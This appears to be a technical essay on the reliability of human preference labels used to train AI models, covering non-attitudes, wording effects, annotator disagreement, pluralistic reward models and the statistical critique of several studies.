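*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) starts by defining the measurand. It distinguishes a model's benchmark accuracy, which is its accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of test questions, from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks.

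The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions is no longer a source of uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer in the worked example also has to choose what her claim covers, since a claim about her particular 2,000 pairs would have a smaller sampling component than a claim about all such pairs.

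Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model for binary labels. These models required more assumptions, but they narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further and separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent accuracy on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question than on the logic task. Average accuracy does not show this difference, just as an overall agreement rate does not show it for annotators.

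Both methods are for evaluation, and neither includes a budget for the human labels that train a model. One of Messing's tests does use human judgements as the reference. Nine people judged which of two countries each of 50 responses favoured, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. AI judges with one arbitrary setup matched the human majority 76.3 per cent of the time on average, and the setup that Messing recommends matched it 80 per cent of the time. He puts the reliability of the nine people's combined judgement at 0.85, but accuracy is calculated as if the majority were correct on every item, so some of the 20 per cent disagreement may be the humans' error.

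*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists as an open question how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate the sources of uncertainty in an evaluation. Evaluators can at least report an interval with a score, but standard training code accepts a preference label only as A or B, with no field for its uncertainty.

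## Labels that record no settled preference

The uncertainty budget for concise answers was based on the assumption that annotators had preferences to report. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied for sixty years what happens when people have none. People mostly answer anyway, and their answers can depend on how the question is asked. If annotators do the same, a developer has to establish that a label records a preference before they can meaningfully estimate its error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* and look for supporting evidence in two public datasets.

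### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. As Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount, Converse argued in 1964 that most of these people had no meaningful attitude and politely picked an option almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

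His simplest model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who guess. Anyone who changes sides between the first two interviews must then be a guesser, with an even chance of changing again in the third. The data could also fit a model in which everyone has a leaning and gives answer A with a fixed probability q. An A followed by a B and a B followed by an A both have probability q(1 − q). The first group changes back with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so on average half of these people change again, whatever q is. An even split is therefore evidence against lasting changes of mind, but it doesn't distinguish people with no opinion from people with a weak one.

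*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which uses the same interviews, rejects the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have true attitudes, partly because a person whose attitude varies over time still has one. Zaller later suggested that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The distinction between weak and absent preferences matters for labels because averaging many answers recovers a weak leaning only if people have one and aren't just guessing.

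### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also have a clear preference each time they are asked, but a different one when the method of asking changes. Slovic reviews the evidence, much of it from gambles, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 per cent put the higher price on the long shot, as did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet.

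Two economists, Grether and Plott, tried to discredit this result. They controlled for thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives and the fact that psychologists had run the experiments, and the reversals remained. A later study found that about nine in ten reversals came from the change of method, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the winnings because both are amounts of money.

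Slovic notes that a pan balance and a sliding scale will agree on which of two objects is heavier, but choosing and scoring can disagree on which of two options a person prefers. AI developers build labels from both choices and scores. The two methods could produce opposite labels even if each were perfectly repeatable, so repeating either method alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

It is uncertain how far the gambling results apply to preference labels. Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which describes only some pairs. Reversals also disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Training annotators might also remove reversals, but it would then be partly creating the preferences it was supposed to uncover. Slovic and two colleagues accepted that surveys about environmental policy partly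 create preferences, and compared the survey designer to an architect rather than an archaeologist.

### One word, several quantities

An annotator with stable preferences may still be judging something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

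Suppose 80 per cent of annotators who read "helpful" as informative choose response A, compared with 30 per cent of those who read it as supportive. If the workforce is split evenly between the two readings, 55 per cent of annotators choose A. If 70 per cent of the workforce takes the first reading, 65 per cent choose A. Collecting more labels would make either figure more precise, but the figure would still depend on whom the vendor happened to hire.

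Repeat labeling won't reveal that annotators interpret a criterion differently, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will agree with herself. One alternative is differential item functioning analysis, which compares groups of annotators who answer alike on most items to find items where they still differ. Another is to interview annotators about what they took the criterion to mean. Adding a definition may not be enough, since a phrase like "assists the user" is open to interpretation too. If two annotators want the same thing but read the criterion differently, the instructions need fixing, but if they read it the same way and want different things, their disagreement is information about their preferences.

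### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into a classification:

| Type | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | Scores for the same item vary over time | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled from whatever stands out | Scores vary between equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
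| Measurement artifact | Misreading, confusion about the scale, or a different reading of the criterion | Illogical scores, or groups that treat an item differently | Repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly still forming | Scores hold steady across times and wordings | Train on it |

They propose four tests of consistency. The first repeats an item later, the second rewords it, and the third changes the order of presentation. The fourth checks whether an annotator takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. For binary labels, they take self-agreement near 0.5 as a sign of guessing. For scores out of 100, they count a difference of up to 15 points as agreement. Two random scores would agree by this rule about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random binary labels.

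The cheapest repeatability check repeats 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If an annotator gives the same label both times on 75 per cent of 20 repeated items, that figure has a standard uncertainty of about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify most annotators who are simply guessing, but not to rank the others.

### Two datasets of ratings

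PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings from people who judged some very similar material more than once, which is rare in public data. Neither dataset consists of direct choices between two responses, although PRISM's scores can be converted into them.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale adds noise to each person's ratings. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking).

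Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of texts to match similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They counted a match as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 matches (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

The 15-point threshold is about one standard deviation of the score differences in each dataset. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 32 per cent would exceed it, so these two rates alone aren't evidence of anything unusual. Differences beyond two standard deviations are more informative. They would make up about 5 per cent of a normal distribution, but they made up 14.7 per cent of a looser set of 3,000 PluriHarms matches, though some of those matches involve prompts that actually differ in harm.

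### Repeated exchanges in PRISM

Almost all of the 136 inconsistent matches in PRISM have identical prompts, but only 65 have identical responses. The other 71 involve different responses, which an annotator may have good reason to rate differently.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their matches. That figure can't come from the same 683 matches, because in an earlier draft only 27 per cent of the annotators in that set had any inconsistent match. It probably comes from a much larger set in the paper's robustness checks, with 43,933 matches at the same similarity threshold and an inconsistency rate of 54.9 per cent. A set that large may include different models' replies to a single prompt, which annotators were supposed to tell apart.

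The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude case, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a constructed-preference case, another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. In an artifact case, a reply that merely repeated the user's words got 47 and 1.

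These cases were selected for their inconsistent scores, so the 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes is not a share of all labels. Twenty-five non-attitudes would be 2.5 per cent of exact repeats if annotators saw 1,000 of them, but 25 per cent if they saw only 100.

The coding rule would by itself produce much of the close link between content and category that Ghafouri and colleagues take as support for their classification scheme. A coder judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each exchange, and decided that no one could about greetings. All 18 cases with generic content were then classified as non-attitudes. The rule would also count a careless movement of the slider on a greeting as a non-attitude.

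Annotators also didn't always rate replies under the same conditions. In PRISM, they scored up to four models' replies together in the opening turn, and two replies from their favourite model in later turns. An annotator could have given "Hi there!" 10 beside a better greeting and 100 beside a worse one. This difference would be a problem for anyone who treats the score as a fixed property of the reply, but it wouldn't mean the annotator had no preference.

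### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven matched pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged the prompts in three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful and should have received a higher score. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons the annotator did score the more harmful prompt higher, by more than 15 points. Not counting these as inconsistent reduces the inconsistency rate from 35.7 to about 20 per cent.

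Only the three equivalent sets test sensitivity to wording. Across them, 16.7 per cent of comparisons differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

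One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the group's average also fell by 15 points, which suggests that many people saw a difference between the prompts. One mentions ignoring alarms, and the other opens with maximising power output. Similar prompts in this dataset may differ by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two.

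The app prompts are better evidence. Their averages nearly match, so individual annotators must have moved in both directions. However, one version rules out exploiting the weaknesses, so it could reasonably get a lower score. The Goldman Sachs prompts add little, because a 30-point difference is unlikely when almost everyone gives scores near zero.

For the app and reactor prompts together, 23 per cent of differences exceeded 30 points and 39 per cent exceeded 15 points. If every annotator had the same normally distributed random error, large enough to produce the first figure, 55 per cent of differences would exceed 15 points. Most annotators were therefore steadier than that model implies, and a minority made very large jumps. Either sensitivity to wording or occasional inattention could produce this pattern.

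On the four sets with a real difference, 7.9 per cent of comparisons went the wrong way by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes. They also surveyed 15 people with reworded prompts and found shifts of at least 15 points in two of the people (about 13 per cent), too few to support a conclusion.

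### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors in ratings don't cancel out. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

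The ratio, though, measures how much an annotator's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not across repeated ratings of the same prompt. Those prompts differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a high ratio even if she would give the same scores next week.

The scale's upper limit adds to the problem. Ratings that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but the maximum is about 22 for ratings that average 95. Dividing by the annotator's own random baseline corrects for this if she scores everything near 100, but not if she scores only the dangerous themes that high. She will then look consistent on those themes because her scores have little room to vary. The −0.65 may therefore reflect the limits of the scale more than how stable strict and lenient annotators are.

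Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their simulation drew five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with using everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Filtering out the less consistent half therefore changed 11.3 per cent of verdicts, whereas the published figure matches the two counts added together (28 of 150, or 18.7 per cent). Picking half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, so a random split is needed to show how much of the 11.3 per cent is due to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

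### Noise models and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a noise model could include parameters for each annotator and item, but argue that this would not be enough because the four types need different treatment. A non-attitude carries no information about values, while a constructed preference carries some, provided the wording stays fixed. They also argue that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissiveness, but that argument relies on the inconsistency ratio.

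Their first reply is stronger, though it is more an argument about data than about models. The method Aczel and colleagues used to rank AI models already assumes that annotators sometimes choose at random, which is a fair description of a non-attitude. A model could also include wording effects. But one label per pair isn't enough to determine whether random choice or wording produced the label, however many parameters the model has. Estimating both effects requires repeated and reworded items.

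The other main objection is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. General carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but someone can pass a check and still misread a later prompt. The variation with content is also weak evidence in PRISM, because the coder used content to assign the categories. Asking annotators to rate the same item again soon after the first rating, and to explain any change, would help separate slips from changes of view.

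### What an uncertainty budget can absorb

Constructed preferences fit well with what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains because the measurand is incompletely described. "Which response she prefers" is incomplete if the answer depends on the method, just as "my weight" is incomplete without a time of day. A developer can narrow the definition to "which response she chooses when both appear side by side", but the claim then covers only that method. Alternatively, the developer can keep the broader claim and add a row to the budget for variation between methods. Suppose equally reasonable ways of asking, beyond those already in the budget for concise answers, give shares with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The interval then widens from 58 ± 8 per cent to 58 ± 10. Spreading the labels over five of those methods would narrow it to about 58 ± 8.4.

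Non-attitudes are harder to include in the budget. If 30 per cent of choices are coin tosses, they pull the observed share towards 50 per cent, and the share among the remaining choices is (0.58 − 0.15)/0.70 = 61 per cent. The flip correction gives the same answer for a flip rate of 15 per cent, since a coin toss is wrong half the time. But with flips, 61 per cent of all intended choices favour the concise response, whereas with coin tosses, 43 per cent of choices reflect a preference for the concise response, 27 per cent a preference for the longer one, and 30 per cent no preference at all. The budget can include the uncertainty in that 30 per cent, but no correction can turn these choices into preferences. A developer would have to report these choices separately, or offer annotators a "no preference" option and count how many use it.

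Non-invariant labels measure more than one quantity, so widening the interval around a single average doesn't solve the problem. In the example with two readings of "helpful", the developer needs to measure informativeness and supportiveness separately, each with its own instructions and uncertainty budget.

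## Disagreement as information about people

Separate instructions for "informative" and "supportive" would remove the disagreement that comes from reading "helpful" in different ways. Some disagreement would remain, because two annotators who interpret the instructions the same way can still want different things from a chatbot. On the pluralist view, a preference dataset should record these differences, and a developer who treats them as error discards information the model should learn.

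### The pluralist case

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, caused by things like carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from human label variation, which is legitimate disagreement. For example, two annotators may both do the job properly, yet one prefers the shorter reply and the other the more sympathetic one. Language researchers long discarded such variation as noise, and more recently began using it to improve their models. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), whether or not performance improves. They ask developers to publish each annotator's labels, to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, and to collect ratings and rankings alongside pairwise choices.

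Xu and colleagues' main evidence is an earlier analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysts attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites the same analysis as finding that disagreement often reflects underspecified tasks, response style and refusals, so the rest of the cases aren't all differences in values. Some of this disagreement might disappear if the developer specified the task better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard in practice to tell legitimate variation from error.

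Perspectivism is the practice of keeping track of who gave each label. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political text, describes a weak version, in which analysts may weight annotators differently but still produce one label per item. In strong perspectivism, analysts model the full distribution of labels and base predictions on the annotators' characteristics. Researchers in the neighbouring field of pluralistic alignment study what a language model should do with these differences, for instance whether it should show several answers or adapt to each user.

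### Three descriptions of a 60/40 split

Suppose 60 per cent of the labels on a pair favour response A and 40 per cent favour B. A Bradley–Terry model turns this into a single score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The minority still affects the size of the difference, but training pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring response, so users who prefer B will tend to get A.

The average also omits how much people care. If A would benefit the 60 per cent by one point each and B would benefit the 40 per cent by five, B does more good on average (2.0 points against 0.6), but the labels would be the same if everyone cared equally. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income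 students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly harms the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled labels rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many are collected. They don't see this as purely a defect, because giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

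A Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. One group values response A at 6 and response B at 1, and the other values A at 3 and B at 9. B has a slightly higher Borda count than A. Adding a third response that both groups value at 2 puts A ahead, even though both groups value A and B the same as before.

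A developer could instead treat the split as two groups, one that chooses A and one that chooses B, and train a reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 annotators in three groups who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate reward models matched 67.9 per cent of the labels, while a single pooled model matched 46.9 per cent. The pooled model was a weak baseline because it did worse than a coin toss. The researchers had also built the groups into the data.

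Real people are hard to group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very small groups supply too little data to train on. Describing annotators as two groups loses the variation inside each group. A 60/40 split in favour of A also isn't enough to identify the groups, because it could come from two equal groups that choose A 80 and 40 per cent of the time, or from other combinations.

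The third option is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this on Anthropic's dialogue labels, some of which record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without marking which labels were which. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of these prompts. A model that used a score near the bottom of each response's range did so on 13 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The gain came from this cautious scoring, since the same model scored the harmful answer higher on 32 per cent of the prompts when its average scores were used. The spread was clearly useful, but it came from two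 sets of instructions, so it provides little evidence about differences in values.

A distribution of preferences does not record who holds which preference, so it can show that 60 per cent of people prefer A without showing which answer a particular user wants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model that predicts individual users accurately may still fail to cover the population.

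### Rewards that match the annotators' shares

Halpern and colleagues represent the distribution with a small ensemble of reward models whose weights sum to one. Each model counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of votes for A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In practice they aim for a small average squared difference, ε, between the two shares.

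A single reward model can only vote 100/0, so its squared error on the 60/40 pair is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can match that split exactly. But the weights are the same for every pair, and the closest these two models can come to a 75/25 split is 60/40. Three models with weights of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25 can match both splits, because the first model alone can vote for A on the 60/40 pair and the first two can vote for A on the 75/25 pair.

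Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a good approximation needs a number of models proportional only to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views at a limited cost in calibration. Their training method builds the ensemble one model at a time:

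1. Fit the first reward model to the annotators' shares instead of the majority verdicts.
2. On each pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the annotators' share.
3. Train a new model to predict what is left over, keeping the earlier models fixed.
4. Adjust all the weights and return to step 2.

One study trained up to eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Three datasets had human annotators, averaging between 3.5 and 7.6 per pair, and the fourth used scores from AI models instead. The benchmark was a hypothetical single reward model that always votes with the majority. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models came closer than this benchmark to the share of annotators who preferred each response. This held on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another.

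The benchmark is hard to beat because it uses the majority verdict on every test pair, but easier to beat because it can only assign probabilities of 100 or 0 per cent, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can output 60 per cent. The main advantage of an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate language model on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

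With four annotators, the share who prefer one response can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. On a pair that splits the population 60/40, that share has a standard uncertainty of √(0.24/4), or about 24 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling error adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected loss, so a developer can still compare ensembles but will overestimate how badly each is calibrated. A bigger problem is the assumption that every annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. If everyone prefers A but 20 per cent of the labels are mistakes, a calibrated ensemble gives a weight of 0.2 to models that prefer B, even though nobody does.

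### Agreement that a forced choice conceals

An annotator who has to choose one response may find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people which responses were acceptable instead of which was best. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

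Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on topics drawn from local online discussions. Each prompt had three responses from different AI models, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. In 70 per cent of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt.

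The 79 per cent is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72 per cent chance of being accepted by at least two of three participants, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and it isn't evidence that they judged from different cultural perspectives. Their written reasons are more informative about their perspectives. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants accepted a pragmatic reply, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. But the sample was small, and Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random, so they don't claim to compare ethnic or regional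 groups.

Much of this is one person accepting more than one response, rather than people disagreeing with each other. A forced choice hides this tolerance because it makes the rejected response look worse even if the annotator thought it was fine. The loss may be smaller in a reward model than in the study, since a reward model can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores instead of discarding one.

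### The identification problem

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Hidden types of annotator are not identifiable from one binary choice per person, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show with a short proof. Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of *d* on some pair, and the other half have exactly opposite tastes, so that their difference is −*d*. The share that chooses A is

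½ × 1/(1 + e^−d) + ½ × 1/(1 + e^d) = ½

This holds for every pair and every value of *d*, including zero. Two strongly opposed camps therefore produce the same data as a population with no preferences, and collecting more of the same data doesn't distinguish them.

Asking each person to choose among three responses shows whether annotators have opposing preferences or none. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and half the annotators strongly prefer shorter answers and half longer ones. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if nobody had a preference. But when people choose from all three, hardly anyone picks the medium response, whereas people with no preference would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an econometric theorem showing that, with unlimited annotators, one such choice from each is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences.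 The theorem requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, and the responses to vary enough in those features. Many varied binary choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

The practical gain has been modest so far. One simulation used three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposed types from 52 and 55 per cent to 58 per cent each, while models trained with the true types known reached 76 and 77 per cent.

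Saravanan and colleagues extend the problem to people with no preference. The three populations below all produce a 60/40 split:

| Population | Repeat labels that differ | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% toss a coin | 40% | 80% |

A developer should average the labels from the first population, serve both groups in the second, and ask a better question, or none, in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous binary labels reveal only the 60 per cent split, not which population produced it. Repeat labels separate lasting differences from chance, as with the earlier 74/26 pair, but telling all such cases apart also requires a "no preference" option. The proof assumes that repeat judgements are independent and that people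 without a preference choose either side equally often, and the tests used only synthetic data.

Pairwise calibration doesn't solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations fit the same shares, and they settle for any ensemble that reproduces those shares. The models in the ensemble needn't match the views of any actual group of people.

### Extension, evidence and authority

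The pluralist case treats annotators as speaking for themselves, but a developer may have hired them for another purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about the community's views. Or they may exercise authority over how the model should behave. The last column of the table asks what could make a single label wrong in each role:

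| Role | Coyne's example | What would make a label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about facts | Is this advice on a drug dose correct? | The facts differ |
| Evidence about community views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive song lyrics? | Only a slip, if the annotator gives her own view |
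| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Only a slip |

The concept of measurement error fits extension well, because the designers can label some pairs themselves and use those labels as the reference. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But this reference is also uncertain. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, so some of what looks like annotator error was disagreement among the designers.

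Error is also well defined for factual questions, where a label can be wrong even if every designer agrees with it. For these questions, annotators' expertise matters more than how representative they are.

When labels are meant to capture community views, what counts as an error depends on the question. An annotator who says whether she finds the lyrics offensive is one draw from the population, and the error is in the estimated share, which may be based on too few people or an unrepresentative group. If she is asked whether most people would find them offensive, she is making an estimate and can be mistaken. Coyne considers agreement coefficients "clearly out of place" for community views, because a divided community should produce divided labels. That seems right if the coefficient is used as a quality score, but it could still be useful as a warning, since near-unanimity on a question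 that divides the public suggests a narrow pool of annotators.

Under the authority role, a label is more like a vote. Coyne describes the annotators as a "mini-legislature" whose decision binds the developer because of who they are, and there is no independent standard by which that decision could be wrong. The procedure is still subject to measurement error, since a voter can tick the wrong box, officials can miscount, and the electoral roll can leave people out. Using a noise-corrected loss to discount a minority's considered choices would amount to overruling voters. Coyne requires the annotators to be a random or representative sample and the developer to agree to be bound by their decision. These conditions are demanding, and suitably representative datasets are still scarce.

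Many projects mix these roles. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense for extension but defeats the purpose of a poll. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. If they applied different standards, their labels measured different things, and Coyne suggests, without testing it, that this partly explains the low agreement in such projects. Coyne recommends a separate task for each quality, with its own annotators and instructions.

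### Who chooses the measurand?

The GUM does not require a developer to treat differences between people as error. Spread between annotators counts as uncertainty only when the measurand is a single value that all of them are trying to report. Suppose 240 of 400 annotators choose A. The individual labels have a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, while the 60 per cent share has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. If the measurand is the share of the population that prefers A, only the 2.4 points count as uncertainty, because the 49 points describe how much people's preferences differ.

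Pluralists also need error estimates, and often more data. If a minority group makes up a tenth of those 400 annotators, a 60 per cent share within the group has a standard uncertainty of 7.7 percentage points. Annotators' slips can also look like real differences of opinion, as when flipped labels turned the earlier 90/10 split into 74/26.

Pluralists answer that this arithmetic starts after somebody has chosen the measurand, and that the choice is a value judgement. A developer could measure the preference of the average user, the preferences within each income group, or the loss to whichever group the chatbot serves worst. In the Pell Grant example, these would lead to different chatbots. A small uncertainty around the first quantity is not a reason to choose it over the others. Coyne likewise describes designing a labelling pipeline as a moral and political decision as well as a technical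 one.

Pluralists face the same problem when they call some variation legitimate, because somebody has to decide that a split over song lyrics reflects a difference in values and a split over a drug dose reflects a mistake. Developers can't use metrology to make that decision either, but they can use it to work out what each choice of measurand requires. They need to know this before collecting labels, because nobody can recover group differences or missing preferences later from a file of anonymous As and Bs.

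## How far annotators agree with themselves and with each other

Annotators disagree partly because people change their minds from one day to the next, partly because they want different things, and partly because of how the task is set up. Developers need to know how much disagreement each source causes, since collecting more labels reduces only some kinds. Most of the recent evidence comes from small studies, and much of it concerns tasks other than choosing between two responses.

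### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a direct retest of pairwise preferences. The researchers tested whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it has stored facts about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one of three AI models answered each question twice, once with nine stored facts about the participant and once without. Participants marked which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

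| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval if comparisons are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61–87% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–77% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–79% |

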